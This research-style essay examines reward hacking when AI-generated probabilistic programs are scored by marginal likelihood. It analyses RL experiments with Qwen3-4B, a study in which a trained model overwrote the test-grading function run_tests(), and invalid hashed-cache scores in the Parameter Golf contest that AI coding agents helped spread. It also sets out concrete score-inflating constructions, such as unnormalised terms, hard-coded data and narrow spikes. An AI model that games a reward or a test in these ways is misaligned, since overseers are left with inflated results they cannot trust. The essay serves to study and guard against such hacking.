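The experiments provide very strong evidence that searching through thousands of sampled programs found exploits, which can happen even if the language model never changes. There is much weaker evidence that the model learned to write exploits more often.

The timing of the coin-flip exploits is the clearest reason for doubt. One program in the catalogue, with a reward of +7.62, dates from step 0, before the model had received any update. Two more patterns date from step 1, including one that reached the cap, and another two from step 2, so half the catalogue appeared after at most two updates. The later entries come from steps 6 to 8, and none comes from the last twenty steps of either run. The catalogue shows that the untrained model could already write these hacks, but they may still have become more common later, because it lists examples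 of each pattern rather than every occurrence.

Each step includes 800 attempts, so even a rare behavior would appear regularly. If the original model wrote a program with an impossible reward once in every 400 attempts, each step would produce about two such programs, which is close to the average over the whole first run.

To see how common such programs are without this training, Karwowski and colleagues collected 200 programs from each of seven other language models. An automatic classifier flagged 11 of the 1,400 programs (0.79%). The rates ranged from zero for Qwen3 Coder 480B and Qwen3 32B to 2%, or four programs, for Mistral 7B Instruct. These counts are too small to rank the models.

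This baseline has two weaknesses as a comparison. The seven models do not include Qwen3-4B, the model that was trained. The classifier also used heuristic checks, whereas the audits during training computed Z by summing over all eight outcomes, so the two methods may flag different programs.

The increase in the table, from 0.79% to as much as 12.5% or 20%, may be due to chance, because the later figures are the highest rates in any single audit of 5 to 10 programs. In audits that small, 12.5% can only mean one failure among eight, and 20% means one among five or two among ten. Suppose that 1% of programs were non-normalised throughout a run, and that the researchers audited eight at each of 29 steps. There would be about a 90% chance that at least one audit showed a failure rate of 12.5% or more, even though the model had not learned to write more of these programs.

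Pooled results are more reliable. Across six coin-flip runs in which no checker screened the programs, the eight-outcome audit flagged 11 of 961 programs, or 1.1%. The 11 programs flagged among the seven untrained models were about 1.0% of those that compiled. On this comparison, training made almost no difference, although the mismatch between the two methods applies here too.

The use of `pm.Potential` is better evidence of learning. It appeared in 4.6% and 3.6% of programs in the two runs, against 0.6% of programs from untrained models. With hundreds of programs sampled, this six- to eightfold difference is too large to be due to chance. However, the untrained figure comes from different language models, and the training figures are averages over whole runs. A model that used `pm.Potential` in 4% of its programs from the start would produce the same averages as one that learned to use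 it. Comparing Qwen3-4B at steps 0 and 28 on the same prompts would distinguish these explanations.

The prompts also weaken any claim that the models discovered these constructs on their own. A model told that `pm.Potential` is available doesn't have to discover it, and the Stan prompt went further by recommending unnormalised terms for a high score. The prompting matters less for judging whether such a training loop is safe, because a realistic prompt may well include the language's documentation, where the same constructs appear.

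*Steering RL Training*, a study of reward hacking in ordinary programming, gives an example of a learned preference. It also used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, on programming problems from the website LeetCode. A function called `run_tests()` graded each answer, but a loophole let the model's code replace that function. The prompt mentioned the function's name but not the loophole.

Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of cases. In every observed run with the loophole and no countermeasure, hacks outnumbered correct answers after about 80 to 100 of the 200 training steps. The trained models hacked in 79% of cases, and in another 14% they gave a correct answer but still wrote their own grading function. Models trained the same way without the loophole hacked in about 0% of cases, so the behaviour came from training on the flawed reward.

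The coin-flip runs showed no such takeover, but they ended much earlier. In LeetCode training, hacking took over well after step 28, even with a higher learning rate than the coin-flip runs used. Longer training on log Z might therefore produce the same takeover. The Stan run lasted 200 steps without one, but it is a poor test because its diversity collapsed, and a model that has almost stopped trying new programs can't reinforce the rare ones.

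### Two versions of the abstract

In the abstract for the conference proceedings, published in August 2026, Karwowski and colleagues write that the trained models find exploits within a few steps, "driving violation rates well above the untrained-model baseline". The claim of early discovery is well supported, though training can't explain the exploit at step 0. The claim about violation rates is not well supported, because it holds for the use of `pm.Potential` and for the worst single audits but not for the pooled audits.

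The same abstract says that SafeStan, the paper's restricted version of Stan, suppresses likelihood hacking "under optimisation pressure", but suppression is hard to demonstrate when the behaviour is already this rare. The body of the paper says more carefully that using its checkers where likelihood hacking emerges "would likely suppress" the exploits the researchers had found. A later revision of the abstract is also more cautious than the proceedings version and fits the experiments better.

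## Has it happened outside a research experiment?

The closest public case comes from Parameter Golf, a contest OpenAI ran in spring 2026 to train the best small language model. Many entrants reported record scores using a lookup table whose supposed probabilities added up to far more than 1.

OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a contest in which an entry's code and weights together had to fit in 16 MB, and the model had to train within ten minutes on eight H100 chips. More than 1,000 people made over 2,000 submissions, and the vast majority of submitters mentioned using AI coding agents. Participants copied OpenAI's starter code, changed it, and submitted it as a pull request (a proposed change to a shared code repository). The code they could change included the function that scored the model, so an entry calculated its own likelihood, as a probabilistic program does.

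### Bits per byte as a log likelihood

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each one from those before it. The contest graded these predictions in bits per byte (BPB) on held-out web text. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, give the formula:

BPB = −(Σ log₂ pₜ) / (number of bytes in the text)

Here pₜ is the probability the model gave the actual token at position t. Multiplying all the pₜ gives the probability of the whole text, just as multiplying the forecasts for three coin flips gave the probability of the sequence. BPB is therefore a log likelihood in base 2, with the sign reversed so that lower is better. Dividing by the number of bytes puts models with different vocabularies on one scale.

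Small differences in BPB correspond to large differences in likelihood. On a million bytes of text, lowering BPB by 0.01 raises the log-likelihood by about 6,900 nats. OpenAI's starting model scored 1.2244, and six weeks of work by the whole field brought the best verified score down to 1.058.

All of this assumes that the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 at each position. A neural language model's last step ensures this by dividing by the total. The problem came from a second predictor that entrants added after that step.

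### How a hashed n-gram cache works

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. Web pages often repeat text, so when the last few tokens have appeared before, whatever followed them then is a good guess at what comes next. An n-gram cache counts these continuations as the script processes the text. RoyiRa (2026), in *Record*, used an n-gram cache and a cache of longer phrases, which was meant to catch cookie banners, menus and legal notices. The neural model scored 1.127 before these additions, and the full system scored 0.1003. A text compressor with the full system's score would shrink web pages eightyfold, compared with about sevenfold for the neural model.

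Storing every n-gram separately would take too much memory. Entrants instead used a hash function, which turns any sequence of tokens into a bucket number in a table of fixed size. In its simplest form, scoring one token takes five steps:

1. Hash the preceding tokens and read the number in that bucket, the context count. It should be the number of times those tokens have appeared.
2. Hash the preceding tokens together with the correct next token, and read the number in that bucket of a second table. This is the pair count.
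3. Divide the pair count by the context count to get the cache's probability for the correct token.
4. Mix this with the neural model's probability and add the log to the score.
5. Add 1 to both buckets.

The division in step 3 would be sound if every n-gram had its own bucket. If a context had appeared ten times, seven times before "the" and three times before "a", those tokens would get probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and every other token would get 0.

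But the tables have far fewer buckets than there are n-grams, so unrelated n-grams share buckets and their counts add up. Because of these collisions, even a token that has never followed the context usually has a pair count well above zero.

The script never reveals this, because it looks up only the correct token. MatoTeziTanka, in *Community Review*, points to the responsible line in one entry, which had reported 1.0240 BPB and described itself as "100% autonomous research":

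```
full_key = <hash> ^ (tgt_np * primes[...]) & mask
```

The variable `tgt_np` holds the correct next token, and the line combines it with the hashed context to choose a bucket. Any other token would have led to a bucket with a similarly inflated count, but the script looked up only the correct token's bucket.

### Adding up the whole vocabulary

The size of the error follows from three quantities. Let n be the number of times the context has really appeared, V the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and L the average number of unrelated counts in a bucket. The context bucket then holds n + L. The true pair counts sum to n over the whole vocabulary, but each of the V pair buckets also holds about L unrelated counts. The total mass of the cache's predictions at that position is therefore

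M = (n + V·L) / (n + L)

The same L appears above and below because the two tables have the same size and each receives one count per token.

With a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, a context that has appeared once, and L = 59, M is 60,417/60, or about 1,007. A table with a million buckets reaches L = 59 after 59 million tokens. The one token that followed the context gets 60/60, or 1, and each of the other 1,023 gets 59/60, or about 0.983, so the cache gives any next token a score that means it was almost certain.

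| Times the context has appeared (n) | M with L = 1 | M with L = 15 | M with L = 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 513 | 960 | 1,007 |
| 100 | 11 | 134 | 381 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 7.0 |

Real buckets fill unevenly, so these are only typical values. Even so, a larger table hardly helps with rare contexts. Making it four times as big reduces L from 59 to about 15, but M only from 1,007 to 960. The mass comes close to 1 only when a context has appeared many more than V·L times, and most long contexts are rare.

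Each individual prediction can look possible. The ratio in step 3 can exceed 1 if the pair bucket is more crowded than the context bucket, but a later adaptation of RoyiRa's phrase cache prevented this by capping the pair count at the context count. With that cap, every reported probability is at most 1 and BPB can't fall below 0, so the entry would have passed a rule against impossible scores.

### What normalisation did to the scores

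Correcting such a cache means dividing each of its probabilities by their sum. In the example of a context seen once, dividing the nearly equal numbers by 1,007 gives every token a probability of about 1/1,024, which is a uniform guess. A uniform guess has a loss of 10 bits per token, or about 4.2 BPB at the 2.4 bytes per token that Paudel and Sheshappanavar report for this vocabulary. The normalised cache therefore holds hardly any information about the next token in rare contexts.

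Without normalisation, the same cache looks excellent. A script that relied on the cache alone would score a perfect 0 BPB on any text if its counts made every ratio equal to 1, even if the counts had nothing to do with the text.

The error was hard to see, even for an entrant who was looking for it. Over a series of versions, Idan3011 (2026), in *Phrase Cache + N-gram Backoff + EMA-GPU*, had lowered the score from 1.19 to 0.27 BPB. Suspecting that collisions accounted for some of the gain, Idan3011 then built a version that looked up the counts for all 1,024 tokens, and described its predictions as normalised. It scored 0.3922. Idan3011 took the rise of 0.12 to be the part of the gain due to collisions, which implied that the rest was real.

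AnirudhRahul (2026), in *Rerun of #972 with actual full-vocab normalization*, found that the code fetched all 1,024 counts and then didn't use their sum. It still divided by the context count:

(count for correct token + β · neural probability) / (context count + β)

The constant β, set to 2, gives the neural model a small influence when counts are low. The distribution is valid only if the denominator uses the sum of the 1,024 pair counts instead of the context count. In the worked example above, that changes the denominator from 62 to 60,419.

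With this one change, the entry scored 1.513 BPB, worse than the 1.147 its neural model achieved alone. Idan3011 had independently found the same mistake, reported corrected scores between about 1.23 and 1.51, and closed the entry, commenting that the "entire n-gram gain is collision artifact".

The corrected score is much better than the 4.2 BPB of a uniform guess because the entry used a fixed 0.5 blend of the cache and the neural model. If the cache had contributed nothing, the correct token would have kept half of its neural probability, adding one bit per token to the score, or about 0.42 BPB here. The actual increase was 0.37 BPB, so the cache was nearly useless in this form.

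Counting n-grams in a cache without collisions could still help prediction on repetitive text. The reruns tested the hashed tables that entrants had used, in which collisions hid most of the signal.

### The organisers' ruling

On 27 March the organisers disallowed hashed n-gram caches. In their reply to RoyiRa, they explained that the caches "do not renormalize correctly" and look ahead to the target token when mixing probabilities, which leaks the text being scored.

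The two objections are closely related. A valid predictor must fix all its probabilities before the correct token is known, as a real compressor would. Every scoring script then has to look up the probability of that token. If the token also influences how the script mixes its two predictors, each possible next token gets a mixture that favors it, and the probabilities can again sum to more than 1. The coin program that set p to the observed flip had the same fault.

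The ruling came after many entrants had built on the technique. In *Return to the Competition*, anthonymaio describes reaching 0.9642 BPB with an n-gram cache. The retroactive ban came on the day that result was announced, and anthonymaio calls it a "rug pull". Entrants generally described their caches openly. RoyiRa's submission included a compliance table and passed every item, but the table covered only training time, evaluation time, file size and whether the script scored each token exactly once. It didn't cover whether the probabilities summed to 1.

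Repeating the run would not have exposed the problem either. RoyiRa reported results from three random seeds, and they agreed to within 0.0001 BPB. OpenAI independently reproduced every entry on its record leaderboard, which is a good defence against invented results. But rerunning a faulty scoring function gives the same faulty score, so the organisers had to examine what the function computed.

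### How the error spread

OpenAI writes that when rule-breaking entries scored unusually well, other agents sometimes copied the ideas and "continued down the same invalid path". The organisers at times received hundreds of submissions a day, too many to read by hand, so they built a bot based on their own coding agent to flag suspicious ones for human review.

The activity around RoyiRa's entry is an example. On 28 March, the day after the ruling, an entrant called newjordan pushed a commit that adopted the phrase cache and described it as "proven" and "legal". The commit lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a co-author. On the same day, another entrant was testing longer phrases one at a time and recorded a gain of about 0.005 BPB for each, the kind of small, repeatable gain that honest tuning also produces.

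A second group of invalid scores, constructed differently, appeared in April. *PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution*, by leon2k2k2k, examines a group of entries that reported between 0.90 and 1.014 BPB, including one of leon2k2k2k's own. These entries mixed the neural model with PPM, a classical compression method that predicts one byte at a time. The neural model predicts whole tokens, so entrants had to convert its probabilities to bytes. They spread each token's log probability evenly over its bytes, so each byte of an n-byte token with probability p was assigned probability p^(1/n).

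A small example, which leon2k2k2k credits to another participant's argument, shows the fault. Suppose two tokens start with the letter a, and each has two bytes and a probability of 0.25. A third token is the single letter b, with probability 0.5. Each two-byte token contributes the square root of 0.25, or 0.5, to its first byte, so the probability that the first byte is a comes to 1. The probability that it is b is 0.5, so the total is 1.5 instead of 1.

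Without PPM, this conversion does not affect the score, because the byte probabilities of the correct token multiply to its original probability. The false gain appears only in the mixture. For the token " today", including its leading space, even spreading gave each of the six bytes a loss of 1.48 nats. The neural model's actual probabilities for the space and the last two letters were close to 1, and most of its uncertainty was about the letters in between. Mixing in PPM therefore appeared to improve predictions of bytes that the neural model already predicted well. The mixture appeared to reduce the loss on this token by 3.99 nats, but with a correct conversion it increased the loss by 0.17 nats.

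The full results reversed in the same way:

| Method | BPB |
|---|---|
| Neural model alone | 1.083 |
| With PPM, log probability spread evenly | 1.032 |
| With PPM, correct byte probabilities | 1.121 |

This error is much smaller than the one in the hashed caches, so it is harder to spot. People would be suspicious of a score of 0.10 but could mistake 1.03 for real progress.

The distinction also matters for research based on the contest. Paudel and Sheshappanavar analysed its submissions and excluded 48 of the 1,478 scored entries because they were below 0.9 BPB, suspecting that validation data had leaked into them. RoyiRa's entry shows that a normalisation fault can also produce such scores. Invalid scores above the cutoff could remain in the sample. The PPM group and the 1.0240 entry that MatoTeziTanka flagged are both above it.

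The paper finds that, among entries scoring below 1.10 BPB, n-gram backoff, which tries long contexts before shorter ones, gave the largest benefit of any technique, 0.080 BPB. It concludes that n-gram blending improved models that were already competitive. But most of the scores came from entrants' own submission files, and none of those below 1.0 was verified. The conclusion needs to be checked on properly normalised entries before anyone relies on it.

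### Differences from the training experiments

In this case, people and their agents chose which ideas to keep based on leaderboard scores, and no language model learned to prefer invalid scores through reinforcement learning. Such selection can favor invalid scores even when nobody intends to cheat, because a coding error that worsens the score gets fixed or discarded, while one that improves it can become the new record and the starting point for everyone else.

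The task also differed in that contest entries were neural networks with elaborate evaluation code, not short statistical programs, and were scored on held-out text. Holding out the text did not prevent reward hacking, because the caches inflated the probability of whatever token came next.

In both settings, though, whoever wrote the model also wrote the function that scored it. The contest is therefore evidence that such errors arise and spread under ordinary competitive pressure, but it can't show how often a model trained on log Z would find them.

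### An older problem in language modelling

Researchers knew of unnormalised language models long before coding agents. *Normalized Log-Linear Interpolation of Backoff Language Models is Efficient* (Heafield, Geigle and colleagues, 2016) discusses the effect of averaging two models with different vocabularies. In its example, the first model gives 0.6 to the word A and 0.4 to unknown words, and the second gives 0.8 to the word B and 0.2 to unknown words, so each model's probabilities sum to 1.

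The first model's vocabulary doesn't include B, so looking up B returns that model's unknown-word probability of 0.4. Looking up A in the second model returns 0.2 for the same reason. The averages are then 0.4 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.3 for unknown words, which add up to 1.3. The total includes each model's unknown-word probability twice, once for unknown words and once for the word that only the other model has in its vocabulary.

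Heafield and colleagues describe workarounds in two existing language modelling toolkits. SRILM replaces the unknown-word probability with zero for the missing words. IRSTLM takes a common vocabulary size from the user and scales the unknown-word probability down to fit.

They also note that ignoring normalisation was particularly common in speech recognition and machine translation. One reason was the amount of computation needed to combine models by multiplying their probabilities instead. This required a sum over the whole vocabulary for every query, and a vocabulary could contain millions of words. That reason is weaker in Parameter Golf, where the vocabulary in these examples had 1,024 tokens. Idan3011's script looked up all of them at each scored position and finished its evaluation in 193 seconds, within the 600-second limit.

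## Can a properly normalised model still mislead the score?

Dividing the hashed caches' numbers by their sum removed the false gains in Parameter Golf. But normalisation only ensures that a score is a probability. A normalised program (M = 1) can still get an excellent log Z and predict new data badly, often because whoever wrote it had already seen the data used to score it.

### Hard-coding the data

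A program can contain the observed flips as constants:

```
pm.Bernoulli("y", p=[1, 1, 0], observed=data)
```

The program above looks much like the copying program, which set p to `data`, but its M is 1 rather than 8 because it gives heads, heads, tails a probability of 1 and the other seven sequences 0. It defines a true joint distribution and would pass the eight-outcome audit. It scores the maximum of 0 nats on the flips it was written for, and minus infinity on any other sequence.

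A softer version sets the three chances to 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01. It scores −0.03 on the memorised flips and −4.63 on a sequence that differs in one place, so it is harder to notice. The possible gain grows with the size of the dataset, and hard-coding a hundred flips raises the score by 69.3 nats over a fair coin.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that, on data the program writer has not seen, the normalised program with the highest expected score is the one closest to the true distribution, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average number of nats lost by using the wrong distribution). The result doesn't rule out a misleading score when the reward is computed on data that the writer could have copied into the program.

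The coin-flip experiments show no sign of memorisation. In one run, a language model judged 9,203 programs and never used the separate label for programs that gamed the reward while keeping a proper density. But memorising three flips gains little, at most 2.48 nats over the unknown-bias program, whereas a free score term could raise the reward to the cap of +20.

### A spike on one measurement

Memorisation can raise the score more when the data are measurements, because a density has no upper limit. Suppose a program models ten measurements as an equal mixture of two normal distributions. The first is a standard normal, which covers all the data reasonably well. The second is centred exactly on the first measurement and has a tiny standard deviation σ.

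The first measurement then has a density of at least 0.2/σ. If σ is one millionth, its log density is at least 12.2 nats, compared with at most −0.92 under the standard normal alone. The other nine measurements lose at most 0.69 nats each, because the standard normal now has only half the weight. The program's score therefore rises by at least 6.9 nats in total, and each further tenfold reduction in σ adds 2.3. The mixture is still a normalised density, with M = 1, however small σ becomes.

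A single normal distribution can't do this with ten different values. As it shrinks around one measurement, the density at the other nine falls towards zero much faster than the density at that measurement rises. The mixture avoids this because its broad component keeps the density at the other nine from falling towards zero.

Statisticians have known about this since the 1950s. *Penalized maximum likelihood for multivariate Gaussian mixture* proves that the likelihood of such a mixture is unbounded for every dataset, so no best-fitting mixture exists. *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (2016) cites a proof that the standard fitting algorithm moves extremely fast towards a solution with unbounded likelihood once it gets close to one. In milder cases, a narrow component fits a few neighbouring points and gives a high but finite likelihood with no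 practical meaning. The usual remedies are to penalise small variances, or to set limits on them, as *Mixture-Models* (2024) recommends.

Those results concern the likelihood at chosen values of the means and variances. Averaging over a prior greatly reduces the problem. If the program treats the narrow component's centre as unknown, most possible centres miss the measurement. A spike ten times narrower is ten times higher, but it covers the measurement for only a tenth as many centres, so the two effects cancel and Z stays finite for a single measurement.

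That protection covers only quantities the program treats as unknown. A program writer that has seen the data can write the centre and σ into the code as constants, which leaves nothing to average over.

### Measurements recorded to one decimal place

Even averaging can fail if two measurements are exactly equal. A narrow spike centred on the shared value raises both densities in proportion to 1/σ, while the chance of the centre falling close enough to that value shrinks only in proportion to σ. The average over centres therefore grows in proportion to 1/σ. If σ is also unknown and has a common prior such as a half-normal, averaging over σ makes Z infinite. M is still 1 because exact ties have probability zero under a continuous model, but ties are common in real data because instruments and people round values.

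Rounding also allows a much broader exploit that works even if the program writer hasn't seen the data. Suppose a weather station records temperatures to one decimal place, always between 10.0 and 29.9 degrees, so there are 200 possible readings. A plain program spreads its probability evenly from 9.95 to 29.95, which gives each reading a density of 0.05, or −3.00 nats. Another program puts a normal spike with a standard deviation of 0.0001 on each of the 200 readings, with equal weights. Its density at every possible reading is 19.9, or +2.99 nats.

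The second program gains 5.99 nats per reading without containing any more information about the weather. Its spikes cover every possible reading, so it gains just as much on next year's data, and testing on held-out data would not expose it. Making the spikes narrower raises the score without limit. Karwowski and colleagues' result about fresh data doesn't apply here because it assumes that the true distribution has a density, and the distribution of rounded data doesn't have one.

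*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes the same problem in models of images. Image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, but researchers often model it as continuous, which can lead to arbitrarily high likelihoods even on test data.

The remedy is to score each recorded value by the probability of the interval it represents. A reading of 21.4 means the temperature was between 21.35 and 21.45. The plain program gives that interval a probability of 0.1 × 0.05, or 1/200. The spike program also gives it 1/200, because one of its 200 equal spikes lies inside. Both now score −5.30 nats, and narrowing the spikes further does not change the score.

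Computing an interval's probability can be difficult for a complicated model. Theis and colleagues recommend a substitute that needs only the density, which is to add uniform noise to each recorded value before scoring it. For whole-number data, with a model density q and noise u between 0 and 1, they show that

∫₀¹ log q(x + u) du ≤ log ∫₀¹ q(x + u) du

The left side is the average score on noisy data, and the right side is the log probability of the interval, which is the score the model should get. The average noisy score can therefore never exceed the score the model should get. The two sides are close for smooth models, but for the spike program the left side is far lower, because nearly all the noisy temperatures fall between spikes. With noise of up to 0.05 degrees in either direction, the program's average score drops from +2.99 to about −41,700 nats per reading.

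Trained models do pick up such details of how data are stored. *Autoregressive Generative Modeling with Noise Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2022) tested image models on pictures whose brightness values had been randomly moved up or down by one step. People can hardly see the difference, but the models' likelihoods fell sharply, enough to undermine or cancel recent years' improvements. Training on likelihood was enough to make the models depend on rounding, without any attempt to exploit it.

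### Narrow, flat and wide priors

A prior is supposed to describe what was known before the data arrived. A program writer that has seen the data can instead place the prior on the value that fits best.

Suppose 100 coin flips give 60 heads. A fair coin scores −69.3 nats, and a coin with a flat prior on its bias scores −69.4, so the data hardly favour either model. If the program fixes the bias at 0.6, or gives it a very narrow prior there, it scores −67.3. The data now seem to favour a biased coin by a factor of about 7.5, but only because 0.6 was chosen after counting the heads. Since 0.6 is written into the code, the model's total mass M is still exactly 1. A program that computed the fraction of heads from its input would get the same score, but its M would be above 1.

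Lotfi and colleagues point out that a prior concentrated on a badly overfitted solution gets a high marginal likelihood. In one sense such a model is extremely simple, since it can generate little besides the dataset it was fitted to. They demonstrate this with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. They used a small neural network to set the average curve and trained it to maximise the marginal likelihood. The network followed the training data closely, but the model made confident, wrong predictions outside the range of that data.

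The opposite choice is to leave the prior as vague as possible. An improper prior does this by giving every real number the same density, so its total is infinite. Suppose an unknown mean μ has a flat density of 1 and the program observes one measurement y with a noise of 1. Then

Z(y) = ∫ N(y; μ, 1) dμ = 1

for every y, and M is infinite. The program scores 0 nats whatever the measurement, whereas a standard normal prior on μ would score −1.27 at best. The density of 1 is also arbitrary. If the program declares a flat unknown θ and uses θ/1000 as the mean, Z becomes 1,000 and the score rises by 6.9 nats. The posterior for the mean is the same in both cases.

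A program with an improper prior is not normalised, so a check on M would catch it. But human modellers often use such priors. When Karwowski and colleagues had a language model translate 1,163 public Stan models into their safe language, flat or improper priors were the main obstacle for 164 of the models. They suggest replacing these priors with very wide proper ones, which restores M = 1.

The score depends on how wide the prior is. Suppose there is one measurement at 0 with a noise standard deviation of 1, and the mean has a normal prior centred at 0. The score is −1.27 nats if the prior standard deviation is 1, and −7.83 if it is 1,000, a drop of 6.6 nats. After ten measurements with an average of 0, the two models' forecasts for the next one have standard deviations of 1.044 and 1.049. These predictions are nearly the same, but the model with the wide prior still scores several nats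 lower.

The cost can change which model wins. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, simulated 100 data points from a straight line with known noise. They then compared a constant, a line and a quadratic curve, using three widths for the priors on the coefficients other than the intercept. These were the log marginal likelihoods:

| Prior standard deviation | Constant | Line (the truth) | Quadratic |
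|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | −158.82 | −155.57 | −156.12 |
| 1 | −158.82 | −156.26 | −157.80 |
| 100 | −158.82 | −160.81 | −166.93 |

With the widest prior, the constant scores highest even though the data slope. Widening the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 100 lowers a model's score by about log 100, or 4.6 nats, for each coefficient with that prior. The line has one such coefficient and the quadratic has two. An even wider prior would make the constant look even more certain, though it would still be the wrong answer.

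The reward for an automated program writer can therefore depend more on prior widths than on the model's structure. A program that includes the right mechanism but uses wide priors can score lower than one that leaves the mechanism out.

### What the early predictions contribute

The usual defence of the marginal likelihood is that it already measures prediction. As with the coin, its logarithm, log Z, is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to each data point after seeing the earlier ones. Fong and Holmes prove a stronger result about cross-validation, which means fitting a model to part of the data and scoring it on the rest. If the order of the data doesn't matter, log Z equals the sum of the average cross-validation scores for every possible size of test set.

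For heads, heads, tails and the unknown-bias program, there are three sizes of test set:

| Flips used for fitting | Flips predicted | Average log score per predicted flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −0.693 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.868 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.924 |
| Sum | | −2.485 |

The sum is log(1/12), the same score as before. Each average covers every way of choosing the flips for fitting, so a single integral gives the same result as testing the model on every possible subset. Fong and Holmes also show that this is the only way of scoring such a sequence of predictions that matches Bayesian updating and gives the same total however the data are ordered or divided.

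The same identity explains why priors matter so much. The first row is predicted before any data has been used for fitting, so its term measures only the prior. In a larger dataset, the first tenth of the terms are predictions made with, on average, less than 5% of the data. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) calls it a bit odd to use test sets as large as the whole dataset. Someone who wants to know how well the fitted model will predict has little interest in how well it would have predicted after seeing almost no data.

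Lotfi and colleagues show how far the early terms can distort a comparison. They generated 100 noisy points from a curve made of sine and cosine waves up to the ninth order. They then compared a model that included all of those waves with one that stopped at the third order and was too smooth to fit the curve. The log marginal likelihood was 28.9 for the correct model and 53.8 for the simpler one, which favours the wrong model by a factor of about 65 billion.

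The more flexible model made poor predictions at first because its prior allowed many wild curves. After about 50 points, it predicted the next point better than the simpler model did. But the early losses counted as much as the later gains, so the simpler model had the better total score until there were 297 points. When the researchers gave the ninth-order model a prior that made the higher-order waves smaller, as they were in the true curve, it did well with both small and large datasets.

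Both papers propose leaving out the early terms. Lotfi and colleagues use a conditional marginal likelihood, which conditions the model on part of the data and scores it on the rest. When they conditioned on 85 of the 100 points, the correct model scored higher, 28.9 to 11.45. Fong and Holmes similarly set aside an initial share of the data. With just 10% set aside, the line scored higher than both rivals at all three prior widths.

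Lotfi and colleagues also compared 25 neural network architectures for classifying images. With tight priors on the weights, architectures with a higher marginal likelihood tended to have higher test accuracy. As the priors became looser, the correlation turned negative, although accuracy hardly changed. This evidence is weaker than the wave example because nobody can compute Z exactly for networks of that size. The researchers used an approximation that they say penalises large networks too heavily, which may explain part of the negative correlation.

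They don't regard any of this as a defect in the marginal likelihood. It measures how likely a model was to produce the data before it had learned anything from them. That is the right measure for comparing two fixed scientific hypotheses, such as theories of Mercury's orbit, but the wrong one for deciding which fitted model will predict best.

### Tuning thousands of settings

Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the early terms doesn't prevent overfitting. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) studies the effect of using the marginal likelihood to tune thousands of settings at once.

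An ordinary Gaussian process uses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the curve's heights at two inputs are correlated. This kernel has only a few adjustable settings. Deep kernel learning passes the inputs through a neural network before applying the kernel, and tunes every network weight to maximise the marginal likelihood. Its developers had argued that the marginal likelihood would automatically limit the model's complexity.

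Ober and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on five standard regression datasets. They split each dataset 20 times, with 90% for training and 10% for testing. All values in the table are in nats per data point. For the ordinary process, and for the deep kernel on the three larger datasets (Kin40K, Power and Protein), the training score is a lower bound on log Z.

| Dataset | Training score, ordinary | Training score, deep kernel | Test score, ordinary | Test score, deep kernel |
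|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −1.66 | 2.47 | −0.33 | −67.55 |
| Energy | −0.07 | 3.01 | 0.15 | −2.63 |
| Kin40K | 0.14 | 1.41 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Power | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Protein | −1.06 | −0.32 | −1.00 | −1.86 |

The deep kernel had a higher training score than the ordinary process on all five datasets, but a lower test score on four. On Boston, its typical test error was only slightly larger (0.41 against 0.37), but its test score was very poor because it had fitted the training data almost perfectly and predicted similarly tiny errors on new data, far smaller than the actual ones.

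Ober and colleagues also trained plain neural networks of the same depth, without a marginal likelihood. The deep kernel had a worse test score than the plain network on Energy, Power and Protein, and a better one on Boston and Kin40K. On Boston the plain network scored even worse than the deep kernel, at −132.41. The marginal likelihood therefore didn't reliably protect against overfitting, but it didn't always make matters worse.

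Averaging over possible values of the network's weights, instead of choosing the best values, did help. On a small test problem, it removed the overfitting completely. On a task of guessing people's ages from photographs, it raised the test score from −4.74 to 0.42. Averaging penalises flexibility only in the parameters it covers, so there had been no penalty for the thousands of weights that the researchers had tuned.

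The developers of deep kernel learning dispute the explanation for these results. The log marginal likelihood of a Gaussian process has two parts:

log Z = −½ log|K| − ½ yᵀK⁻¹y + constant

Here K is the matrix of covariances between the data points, including noise. The first part penalises complexity, and the second measures how well the model fits the data y. Ober and colleagues prove that if the model can adjust its overall scale, the second part always ends up at −N/2 for N data points, so kernels can then differ only in the first part. They argue that a flexible kernel improves the first part by making all the data points highly correlated, even those that have little to do with each other.

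Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, reply that the best overall scale depends on how well the kernel fits the data, so data fit still affects the first part. They add that the argument would also apply to ordinary kernels, which would then produce almost straight lines, but in practice they don't.

The algebra in the reply is correct, but the objection about ordinary kernels is less convincing. Ober and colleagues had said that lowering the scale would harm the fit, and that their mechanism requires a kernel flexible enough to avoid that harm. An ordinary kernel with a few settings isn't that flexible. Lotfi and colleagues, including Wilson, found a mild form of the effect even in an ordinary kernel, which produced overly smooth curves when there were fewer than about 20 data points.

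Both sides, including Wilson and colleagues, agree that the marginal likelihood can overfit when a model doesn't represent uncertainty about the settings being tuned. For automated modelling, this matters more than their disagreement, because a generated program can contain any number of such settings as plain constants.

### Searching over programs

A search over programs chooses the distributions, the variables and their dependencies, as well as tuning constants. Averaging within a program penalises that program's flexibility, but log Z does not account for how many other programs the search tried.

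For programs written before anyone saw the data, the effect of searching is modest, and normalisation is what limits it. Suppose the true distribution gives dataset y the probability P(y). The average of Z(y)/P(y) over datasets drawn from the truth is

Σ P(y) × Z(y)/P(y) = Σ Z(y) ≤ M = 1

where the sums cover the datasets that can occur. An average of at most 1 means that the ratio can exceed 20, for example, at most one time in 20. With k programs, the chance that at least one of them exceeds a given ratio is at most k times as large. So if 800 normalised programs compete, as in one step of the coin-flip training, there is at most a 5% chance that the best of them beats the truth by more than log(800/0.05), or 9.7 nats.

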